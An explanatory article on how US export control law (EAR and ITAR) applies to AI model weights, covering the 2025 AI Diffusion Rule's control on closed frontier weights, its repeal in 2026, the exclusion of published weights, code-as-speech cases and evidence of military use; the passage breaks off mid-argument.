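# Export controls on AI model weights and military end-use rules

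## How export control law works, and where AI models fit in it

Export controls are laws that require an exporter to get a government's permission, usually a license, before transferring certain goods, software or knowledge to a foreign country or a foreign person. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and civilian products with military uses, away from adversaries. The laws cover physical goods such as machine parts, as well as blueprints, computer programs and even conversations between engineers. The controls on software and knowledge are the ones relevant to artificial intelligence.

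For the purposes of export law, an AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights, the code and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them private and sell access over the internet (closed-weight models). How far export law covers any of this is not fully settled. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, writes that the common international standards are open to interpretation here, and that many states are unsure how to apply them at home. The United States has gone furthest in trying to settle the question.

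One example can illustrate most of the legal terms. Suppose a US company has trained a general-purpose model that answers questions, translates and writes software. The company keeps the weights on its own servers in the United States. One of its engineers grew up as an Iranian citizen, later became a Canadian citizen, and now lives in the United States on a work visa. A logistics firm in Brazil wants to use the model.

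### Four questions about a transaction

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that handles licenses for civilian and dual-use exports. *Part 732*, its step-by-step guide for exporters, requires a company to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The company in the example would be exporting some part of its model to a logistics firm in Brazil, which would presumably use it to route trucks. BIS also asks about conduct such as financing or freight forwarding in support of a weapons program, but that matters less here.

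Whether an export needs a license depends on the answers to these questions together. A sensitive item may go to a close ally without a license, while ordinary software may need one if the buyer is on a government blacklist. BIS states that only classification, destination, end user, end use and the conduct of US persons determine whether a license is required. A model's technical properties can therefore affect the requirement only through classification, unless officials consider them when deciding which users or uses to restrict.

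### Two regimes and the order between them

US export controls are split between two sets of rules. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, cover civilian and dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers under the Arms Export Control Act, cover weapons and other defense articles, defense services, and related technical data. The State Department adds entries to the ITAR's list of controlled items, the United States Munitions List (USML), with the Defense Department's agreement.

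An exporter starts with the U.S. Munitions List (USML). If the USML describes the item, even in a catch-all paragraph, the exporter follows the ITAR and does not need to check the Commerce Department's list. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774—Commerce Control List Order of Review* states that "the ITAR effectively trumps the EAR". The exporter turns to the Commerce Control List only if the USML does not describe the item and no other agency has exclusive jurisdiction over it. The exporter first checks that list's spacecraft entries and "600 series", which both contain items once covered by the ITAR, and then checks the remaining entries.

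Each entry on the Commerce list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives one of ten broad categories, and the letter after it gives the type of item. D means software, and E means technology, which here refers to technical information. BIS created ECCN 4E091 in January 2025 for certain closed model weights. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is classified as EAR99.

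"Subject to the EAR" covers much more than the list. According to BIS's *Part 734*, it includes everything located in the United States, all US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products with enough US content or based on US technology. The main exclusion is published software and information. BIS has jurisdiction over any item subject to the EAR, but the exporter must answer the remaining questions to determine whether the item needs a license.

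The company's model is unlikely to fall under the USML because nobody built it for a weapon, but a company in doubt can ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. According to eCFR's *Subpart B—General Policies and Processes*, the officials who make that ruling weigh the article's form and fit, its function and performance capability, and the history of its design and use. Under a note in the revised text of the ITAR's opening part, which the government first printed after the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.55 Access Information* (2022), intended military or civilian use is not, by itself, a factor. The model would therefore not become a defense article just because the Brazilian customer was the Brazilian army.

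*Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), by the law firm Steptoe, surveyed the Commerce Department's rules and found no ECCN that broadly covered general-purpose AI software. It did find dozens that might cover software for a particular job, such as designing certain advanced chips, supporting certain cameras or steering an unmanned submersible. These entries cover software because of the hardware it serves, so a model that serves no particular hardware falls under EAR99 unless BIS writes an entry for models themselves.

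### Exports that cross a border and exports that do not

An export, in the plain sense, is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. If the company sends a copy of the weights to the logistics firm's servers in São Paulo, that is an export to Brazil. If the firm forwards the copy to a subsidiary in Portugal, that is a reexport, and US law still applies because the weights are of US origin. If the firm instead gives the copy to another company in Brazil, or puts it to a new use there, that is an in-country transfer. Under BIS rules, a company can store unclassified files abroad without exporting them if it protects them with strong end-to-end encryption, meets certain security standards, and does not deliberately store them in a country under a US arms embargo.

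The engineer's case is different because nothing leaves the building. Under the EAR, a company makes a deemed export when it releases, or reveals, technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Steptoe summarizes the definition of a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees. The engineer is on a work visa and therefore counts as a foreign person. If the same engineer had a green card, the deemed export rule would not apply.

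A deemed export needs a license only if the company would need one to send the same material to the engineer's country. BIS determines that country by the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, which here is Canada. The ITAR is stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a release counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship. If the company's work fell under the ITAR, showing this engineer a technical drawing would be an export to both Canada and Iran.

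### License requirements, exceptions and presumptions

For an item with an ECCN, the exporter next checks the Country Chart, which has a row for each country and columns for the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The item's ECCN entry lists the reasons that apply to it. For an export to Brazil, an X in Brazil's row under any of those reasons means the exporter needs a license, unless a license exception applies. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter who meets its conditions export the item without applying.

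The chart does not apply to the company's model because the model is an EAR99 item. But some prohibitions apply to every item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the list. Some concern embargoed countries and people who have lost their export privileges. Others are end-use controls, which are license requirements that depend on who will use an item or for what. BIS can impose one on a single company by letter. License exceptions seldom help with any of these prohibitions. The company may therefore send its model to Brazil without a license as long as the logistics firm is who it appears to be and does what it says it will do. BIS lets an exporter rely on the customer's word unless there are "red flags", such as an order that makes no sense for the buyer's business.

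When an export requires a license, the rules usually also state how BIS will review the application. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a specific reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, which BIS adopted for advanced chips bound for certain sensitive destinations, the applicant has to show why the export should be an exception. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular facts with no presumption either way. A license requirement can therefore be close to a formality or close to a ban, depending on the review policy. A license can also come with conditions, and breaking one is itself a violation.

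Under the ITAR, by contrast, an exporter needs the State Department's approval for every export of a defense article, to any country, unless an exemption applies. According to the eCFR, the department may refuse or revoke a license whenever it considers this good for national security, foreign policy or world peace, or "otherwise advisable", and these decisions can't be reviewed under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually use to challenge agency decisions in court. For a developer, which regime a model falls under may therefore matter more than any later question.

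### Weights, code, access and answers

So far, "the model" has meant a file that somebody sends somewhere. But people who talk about controlling AI models may mean any of four things, and a rule that covers one can fail to cover the others at all.

The weights are the closest thing to a traditional export. They are valuable and can cross a border in one transmission, after which the company loses control of them. SIPRI notes that a model may count as software or as technology. The classification matters for the engineer because BIS applies the deemed-export rule to technology and source code but not to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The engineer's work with the weights could therefore amount to a deemed export to Canada if they are technology, but not if they are more like object code. The classification matters less for the Brazilian customer, since sending a copy to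 São Paulo is an export either way.

The code is the set of programs that train and run the model. Engineers are the main concern here because they routinely read source code. Much of the underlying method is public, though, and SIPRI points out that basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that they would seldom meet the legal tests for control, even where the finished model would. Companies also often send training data abroad for people to label, and Steptoe warns that if the data includes controlled technical information, sending it may itself be an export.

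The Brazilian firm would most likely buy access to the model. Its staff would send requests to a server in the United States and receive replies, and no copy of the weights or code would go to Brazil. The definitions above were built around items that move and information that somebody reveals. Remote use fits neither well, so it is unclear whether the company providing access exports anything other than the replies. The US government has restricted remote use anyway. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic, a leading US developer, to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so a company under such an order would have to consider its own foreign engineers' accounts as well as its customers'.

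The legal status of a model's answers depends on what they contain. BIS has no interest in a reply about delivery routes in Brazil. But Steptoe gives the example of a model that writes out technology for certain optical sensors, or for plants that make certain chemicals, in enough detail to match an ECCN. That text might be a controlled export to whoever reads it, even if the model itself is EAR99 and the company did not know anyone had asked.

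All four are transferred as data, which makes enforcement hard. Customs officers cannot inspect a download, and SIPRI says authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to detect and prove a violation.

### Capability assessment

A capability assessment tests what a model can do, or help a user do, in a given domain, with and without its safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a recent example, a joint test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the test in July 2026. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS. On a simulated corporate network that takes an attacker 32 steps to cross, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5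 for the leading American models, and it crossed the whole network in one of ten attempts. On a set of 41 recent flaws in a browser engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so on about twenty. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do.

None of the four questions requires a result of this kind. The company can classify its model, look up Brazil, screen the logistics firm and ask about its plans without running the model. Performance does matter elsewhere in export law. The entries for chips and cameras depend on technical specifications, and the State Department weighs performance capability when it decides whether something belongs on the munitions list. But those products have data sheets, while there is no agreed figure for how much a general-purpose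 model would help someone attack a network, and any figure would change with every update. A model could become far better at such attacks and still be classified as EAR99.

Nobody can learn from Kimi K3's scores who will download it or why, which the questions about recipients and uses are at least meant to find out. Which scores matter also depends on which of the four things the customer gets. If the Brazilian firm holds the weights, it can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, so the scores that matter are those measured without safeguards. If the firm only has access, the company still controls the safeguards, and the scores with them in place are a better guide to what the firm could do.

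## The January 2025 control on closed model weights and its repeal

The US government first put model weights on its export control list through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips and how much computing power each country could buy, but a much shorter part created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of the largest closed models. One reason for the control was that someone who holds a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards.

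The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, but exporters had until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry remained in the regulations until November 19, 2026. Its text is still worth reading closely because anyone who writes a new control on weights will have to decide, as BIS did, how to measure a model and whom to trust with it.

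### The military reasons

BIS relied first on the US intelligence community's February 2024 annual threat assessment. According to that assessment, AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, support offensive cyber operations, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. BIS also cited its own findings from October 2022, when it first restricted advanced chips. It had concluded that certain foreign militaries would use AI to make faster and more accurate decisions and to improve planning and logistics. They would also use it in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming.

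BIS did not report testing any particular model on these tasks. It forecast that models trained with 10^26 operations would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security, and said that technical experts across the government agreed.

The argument for controlling weights in particular was that good ones are scarce. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and a rival can reverse engineer much of the rest. Good weights are far harder to get, because producing them takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, and the code is useless to an adversary without them. BIS was relying on the rule's chip controls, since an adversary with enough chips could train its own weights. A control on American weights would then delay the adversary and raise its costs without stopping it.

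### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters", or weights, of an AI model whose training took 10^26 or more operations. It did not cover the architecture, the code or the model's answers, and BIS said it was placing no new restrictions on access through applications and programming interfaces. BIS also excluded published weights, mainly because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being.

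BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because companies had already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models. It called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures.

BIS controlled 4E091 model weights for reasons of "regional stability" and applied the control to every destination, so exporters did not need to check the Country Chart. Sending the weights to London or Beijing required a license unless a license exception applied. A US company's permanent regular employees could work with the weights without a license even if they were citizens of another country, such as Brazil or China.

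### How to count operations

The total included the first round of training, called pre-training, and all later training, such as fine-tuning. It did not include the work of collecting and preparing data. To show exporters how to count, the Bureau of Industry and Security worked through a model with a single layer and N parameters. Passing one piece of data forward through that layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes twice as many, or 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and training on D pieces costs:

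operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, a piece of data is a token, which is a word or part of one. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only those active parameters. The formula is approximate for real models, which have many kinds of layers, but it is accurate enough to show where the threshold fell.

A model with one trillion (10^12) active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has a total of 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12, or 9 × 10^25, so the entry did not cover it. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer would have needed a license or an exception to send the weights anywhere abroad. A model of this size reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. Because later training counts, the first model would also have crossed the threshold if the developer had trained it on another 1.7 trillion tokens.

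Two models on either side of the compute threshold might perform almost identically. But developers of large models fix a compute budget before training starts, so they could know at that point whether the entry would cover the finished model. A performance test can't tell them this in advance because it requires a trained model.

BIS added a rule about synthetic data, which is training data written by another model. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations went on unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to write that data. If the writing model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. Suppose a company trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text written by its own closed model, which took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. Neither model reaches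 the 10^26 threshold alone, but the small model's official total is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the entry covers it.

The rule was presumably meant to stop a company from training a huge model, keeping it at home, and exporting a small one that had learned from it. It would have been awkward to follow when the training text came from another company's closed model, because the developer would have needed that company's training figures, which such companies often keep secret.

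### Closed models built on open ones, and a threshold that could rise

A company can download an open model, train it further and keep the new weights private. BIS exempted such a model unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a reference total, whichever was higher. If the open model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, a company that added 2 × 10^25 would reach exactly 10^26 and still be exempt. If it added 3 × 10^25, the entry would cover the result.

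BIS drafted this part of the rule carelessly. It gave the limit as 2 × 10^25 in its explanation of the rule but 2.5 × 10^25 in the regulation itself, which is the figure that would have counted. The reference total was the operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry had two notes with that number, one explaining how to count a model's operations and the other exempting weaker models. In the example the answer is the same either way, but a company nearer the limit would have had to ask BIS.

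The control exempted closed weights less capable than the best open ones. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when they could download a better one for free. To apply the exemption, officials would identify the most capable published model, using a combination of widely used benchmarks. They would then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations would be exempt. If the estimate were 3 × 10^26, for example, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be exempt. BIS also specified that the figure should not fall as training methods improved. An exporter could rely on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, or could ask BIS for a ruling.

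This was the only part of the entry that depended on a model's measured performance, and officials would have measured the open model. The closed model qualified by its operation count, so a developer with unusually efficient methods could have exported weights that outperformed every open model, as long as the count was low enough. The benchmarks were also general, and the text did not mention weapons or cyberattacks. It did not matter who published the open model, so a strong enough release from a Chinese company, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, could have freed American closed models from American controls.

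### Who could receive the weights

BIS created a license exception for 4E091 weights, and no other exception was available. It let qualifying companies receive the weights without a license almost anywhere, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. To qualify, a company and its ultimate parent both had to be headquartered in the United States or in one of 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

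Ownership therefore mattered more than location. A US company could have used the exception to put its weights in its own data center in São Paulo, but not to give them to a Brazilian logistics firm or that firm's subsidiary in Paris. Portugal, Poland and Switzerland were not on the list either, so the same limit applied to their companies.

Everyone else had to apply for a license under a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of all of the model's capabilities, and that weights are so easy to copy that one leak would probably lead to more. BIS wrote in its general description of the framework that officials would consider the model's performance when they reviewed applications, but the review policy in the regulation depended only on where the recipient and its parent company had their headquarters.

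Favored companies also had to meet security conditions by January 15, 2026. The facility that stored the weights had to follow the federal government's standards for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country could not enter the data center unescorted.

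Other conditions dealt with theft over the network. The company had to keep the weights on machines no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave through each connection to them. If a connection was fast enough to leak the full weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, that speed is about 127 kilobytes per second. A popular chatbot could send out text faster than that, so most large services would have needed the narrow interface.

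### Models trained abroad or on rented computers

To prevent developers from avoiding the control by training in another country, BIS added a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology. If a company outside the United States trained a 4E091 model on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too. They remained so even if the model was trained further on other chips. BIS had found that many foreign developers were using chips subject to the EAR or planned to.

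Suppose a French company had trained a model in Paris with 2 × 10^26 operations on American-designed chips. It could have shared the weights with a Canadian company under the license exception. It would have needed a US license to share them with a Polish company, even though France and Poland are both in the European Union and no American had worked on the model.

BIS also added red flag 28 to its official list of warning signs. It applied when a cloud provider helped train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or parent company was outside the favored countries, because a US subsidiary might send the trained weights to its parent. The provider had to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding and abetting a violation. Companies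 in favored countries that bought advanced chips under the same license exception also had to promise not to rent them out for such training without BIS's approval.

### The repeal

Some lawyers expected the rule to last. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a client memo from late January, advised companies to prepare for the rule because the policy concerns behind it would continue to motivate the new administration.

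According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS announced on May 13, 2025, that it would publish a formal notice rescinding the rule and issue a replacement later. In the meantime, it would tell its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The same day, it warned companies that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, risked breaking US export law. Kharon, a research firm that covers trade restrictions, read the new guidance as a narrower effort aimed at China's access to advanced chips and models.

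The government objected to the rule as a whole. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports BIS's statement that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulatory requirements and damaged diplomatic relations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes another BIS statement calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising something much simpler. In these statements, BIS did not object to the control on weights in particular or dispute its earlier findings about foreign militaries.

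The press release did not amend the regulation, so the duty to get a license for 4E091 weights formally began on May 15, 2025, as planned, and a later official could have withdrawn the instruction not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, to decide whether the press release counted as a rule.

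BIS's plans also seemed to change. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2026), it planned to rescind "portions" of the framework and write a more streamlined one. The same blog reported in February 2026 that a final rule had reached the White House for review under the new title "AI Action Plan Implementation".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule effective November 19, 2026, formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule under a different title and rulemaking number. It removed the worldwide license requirement and the AI Diffusion Rule's other changes. BIS stated there that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", which does not mean it was never in effect. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that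 companies that wanted to use the license exceptions early could do so from the start.

No new control replaced the one on weights. The new controls BIS describes in the November rule concern chips and the computing power that foreign data centers rent out. A general-purpose model's weights are therefore EAR99 again, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. An exporter needs a license for them only under the prohibitions that can apply to any item subject to the EAR, as Anthropic did after the June 2026 order.

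### The case for the rule and the case for repeal

The best argument for the weights control is that a leak is permanent. A government can stop selling chips, and the ones already sold wear out, but it cannot recall a leaked file. The control also covered only a few very large models and left foreign customers free to use them over the internet, so most of the economic benefit could still reach them.

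The control's likely benefit is harder to judge. BIS observed that developers kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves, so there were few exports to stop. The most likely threat was theft, which a license requirement would not prevent. The security conditions would have helped against theft and were probably the most useful part of the scheme, but 4E091 applied them only to copies that went abroad. The entry did not require developers to guard weights they kept in the United States.

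BIS also hoped that the framework would give people time to understand the risks of each new generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread worldwide. That is a reasonable use for a delay, but the entry did not require anyone to test models during that time. A developer could have obtained a license or used the exception without running any evaluations.

The complaints about complexity and diplomacy were fair, even for the weights part alone. The synthetic data rule and the two versions of the fine-tuning limit would have required a lot of legal work. Requiring a French company to get American permission to share its own model with a Polish company was also bound to cause resentment. But BIS could have fixed these faults by lengthening the list of countries, dropping the foreign direct product rule or simplifying the counting, while still requiring decent security for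 frontier weights stored abroad. The government gave no reason for abandoning that requirement, and the word "portions" in its 2025 agenda suggests that it once considered keeping some of the framework.

In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security still warned that foreign actors could use advanced models to develop better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to coordinate cyber-espionage. It responded by tightening control over computing power. Most exports of advanced chips to Brazil and four other countries now require a license because of the risk of diversion. A Brazilian firm that wants to run a frontier model on its own premises may therefore need a US license for the chips, although the developer can usually send it the weights without one.

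## Why published weights fall outside the controls

BIS chose to leave published weights out of ECCN 4E091, but a new list entry could not have controlled them anyway, because the EAR do not apply to software or information that anyone can freely get. A developer who posts a model's weights on a public website takes them out of the regulations, however capable the model is.

### What counts as published

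Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This can happen through subscriptions, libraries, open conferences or websites anyone can visit, among other routes.

If the US company with the general-purpose model keeps the weights on its own servers, they are subject to the EAR because they are in the United States. If it then posts them on a public site and lets anyone copy and share them, they meet the definition of "published". Published software and technology are not subject to the EAR, so ECCNs, the Country Chart and the end-use controls on items do not apply to them. The company therefore needs no license when the Brazilian logistics firm or a Chinese military institute downloads the file. BIS can still restrict what Americans themselves do for a foreign weapons program.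 Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* also warns that sending even public information to an embargoed country may require a license.

An older set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, explained that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The explanation concerned scientific papers, but posting weights raises the same problem. The weights are unpublished until they go online, so posting them might look like an export in itself.

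Sending someone a private copy before release is riskier. Section 734.7 lets authors send manuscripts, datasets and algorithms to foreign co-authors, reviewers and conference organizers if they intend to publish, but it does not mention weights or business partners. Britain has a similar exclusion, but HEECA's guide to it, *When are items "decontrolled"?* (2022), warns that intending to publish is not enough.

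Whether weights count as published also depends on the terms of release. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and share it, so those weights clearly count as published. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Meta at first gave its Llama weights only to applicants who had passed a check and signed its terms, and that someone soon leaked them. Meta's release was restricted, but the definition does not specify who has to do the publishing, so it is unclear whether a leak would end US control over the file.

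Because 4E091 covered only closed models, a US developer could have posted the weights of its largest model for the whole world, including every foreign army, without seeking permission. If it had instead kept the model closed and applied to send the weights to one Portuguese company, it would have faced a presumption of denial. The control therefore worked only as long as developers had their own commercial reasons to keep the weights secret.

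BIS could narrow the exclusion, as it already has for two kinds of file. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets certain conditions. The EAR also covers files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun or its frame. These gun files closely resemble weights, since people mostly download both to run on a machine. BIS could add a similar paragraph for weights above some level of capability, but it would have to decide how to measure that level.

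### The narrower rule for military items

The ITAR exclude information in the "public domain", but *§ 120.34* of the Code of Federal Regulations defines this with a closed list. The list includes newsstands, libraries, patents, conferences in the United States and fundamental research at American universities, but not posting on the internet. A general public release counts only if the responsible US government department has approved it.

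A developer therefore cannot take a model outside the ITAR just by uploading it. If the State Department treats the weights as technical data for a weapon, the developer needs approval before posting them. In 2015 the department proposed to state explicitly that information released without approval is not in the public domain. Export Law Blog's *That Was Then; This is Now* (2015) called this a Catch-22. An exporter needs approval to publish anything that is not already public, and information does not count as public until its release has been approved.

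### Code as speech

Any attempt to control published weights would probably end up in court, where both sides would cite two cases from the 1990s about encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle. The arms rules of the time controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a code that is hard to reverse. Bernstein built Snuffle from such a function, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to publish it. The Commerce Department later took over these controls and kept the license requirement for code in electronic form, but exempted the same code printed on paper.

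In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer, but the majority answered that a bit of "direct functionality" does not remove the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

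A license requirement for publishing code was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Courts allow these only with strict safeguards, and the encryption rules had few. Officials could refuse a license on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred the case to the president. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

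According to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, the case went back to the trial court, and in 2003 the judge found that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

The other case is more useful as precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing the code but required a license for an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that what the code can do matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. But the government has to show that the harms are "real, not merely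 conjectural" and that its rule would actually reduce them. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption controls passed this test, because the government had just rewritten them.

The government relaxed the restrictions before the courts settled the matter, and most were gone by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this change to industry pressure and to the spread of cryptographic knowledge through academic papers and open-source software.

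### Whether weights are speech

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the code that trains and runs a model, but not the weights. Engineers read and discuss the code, but nobody reads trillions of parameters or uses them to explain an idea to a colleague. Weights are instructions to a machine, which makes them more like object code than source code. The paper overstates how much *Bernstein* supports this argument, though. It says the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but the panel expressly took no position on whether object code is protected.

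The comparison with object code seems right for most people who download a model. It is weaker for researchers, who publish weights so that others can test their claims and study how models work. The *Bernstein* majority valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and try to break it. A court could reason the same way about weights that a university lab releases with a paper, though less readily about a company's product.

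Even if weights are speech, a license requirement might survive. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept one that has proper procedural safeguards. Lawmakers could fix the faults the Ninth Circuit found by adding clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right to go to court. The Sixth Circuit's test could be harder to pass. The government would want test results for the particular model to show that the harm is real, and it would have to explain how blocking an American release reduces that harm when a similar Chinese model is available to download.

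In August 2026, federal officials told AI companies that a new voluntary review of advanced models before release would exempt open-weight ones, although the officials were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. If the aim is to catch dangerous capabilities, the review should prioritize open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a company that finds a problem in a closed model after release can add safeguards or withdraw it.

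### What is known about military use

In 2020, BIS tried to control one military use of AI by restricting software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images, if the software also had a graphical interface and processed the images in certain ways. Henderson and colleagues point out that the rule did not cover general-purpose models, and that someone had since shown how to adapt CLIP, an open image model, to analyze satellite images with free tools. Anyone who wanted the controlled capability could therefore build something close to it from parts that were outside the EAR.

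The best-known case involving a language model is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built it from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They trained the model further on about 100,000 military dialogue records to answer questions and help process intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had little means of enforcing them.

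The report is good evidence that American weights reached Chinese military researchers and were easy to adapt, but poor evidence of a military advantage. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether ChatBIT had entered service. Even without an exemption for published weights, the 10^26 threshold would not have covered the original model. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens, at least as many as the early Llama models used, takes about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a six-hundredth of the threshold.

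Later reporting is mostly about Chinese models. In June 2025 Reuters quoted a senior US official who had counted more than 150 references to the developer DeepSeek in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers, a figure Reuters could not verify. In October 2025, after its own review of research papers, patents and tenders, Reuters reported that about a dozen military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. It also reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that the company said used DeepSeek's model to carry out combat-support tasks autonomously.

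Tenders and manufacturers' displays show what an army wants to buy and what companies hope to sell, but they do not measure how well the systems work. A reference to DeepSeek may mean only a chatbot for office work. Still, the records make it hard to argue that the Chinese military depends on American weights. It has domestic models to build on, and US export law does not control whether DeepSeek gives its weights to a customer in China.

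### How far open models trail closed ones

The British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests how far open models trail closed ones in one dangerous field, cyberattacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the browser-engine benchmark, up from 24 percent for the best earlier open model. But the best closed models could exploit about half the flaws to run code of their choosing, while Kimi K3 could do so with none. The simulated company network would take a human expert about 20 hours to cross. The strongest closed models crossed it in six or seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 crossed it once. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is real but narrowing, though they caution that the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is quite uncertain because it rests on one benchmark.

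Even a gap of a few months could mean a large difference in capability, because the models are improving quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model from eighteen months earlier.

### Whether controlling closed weights is pointless

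Critics of controls on closed weights often argue from foreign availability, the idea that a control achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. Applied to AI models, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of controlling closed weights is to deny adversaries a capability.
2. Adversaries can download open weights with a comparable capability for free.
3. The US government cannot take those weights back or stop foreign developers from publishing more.
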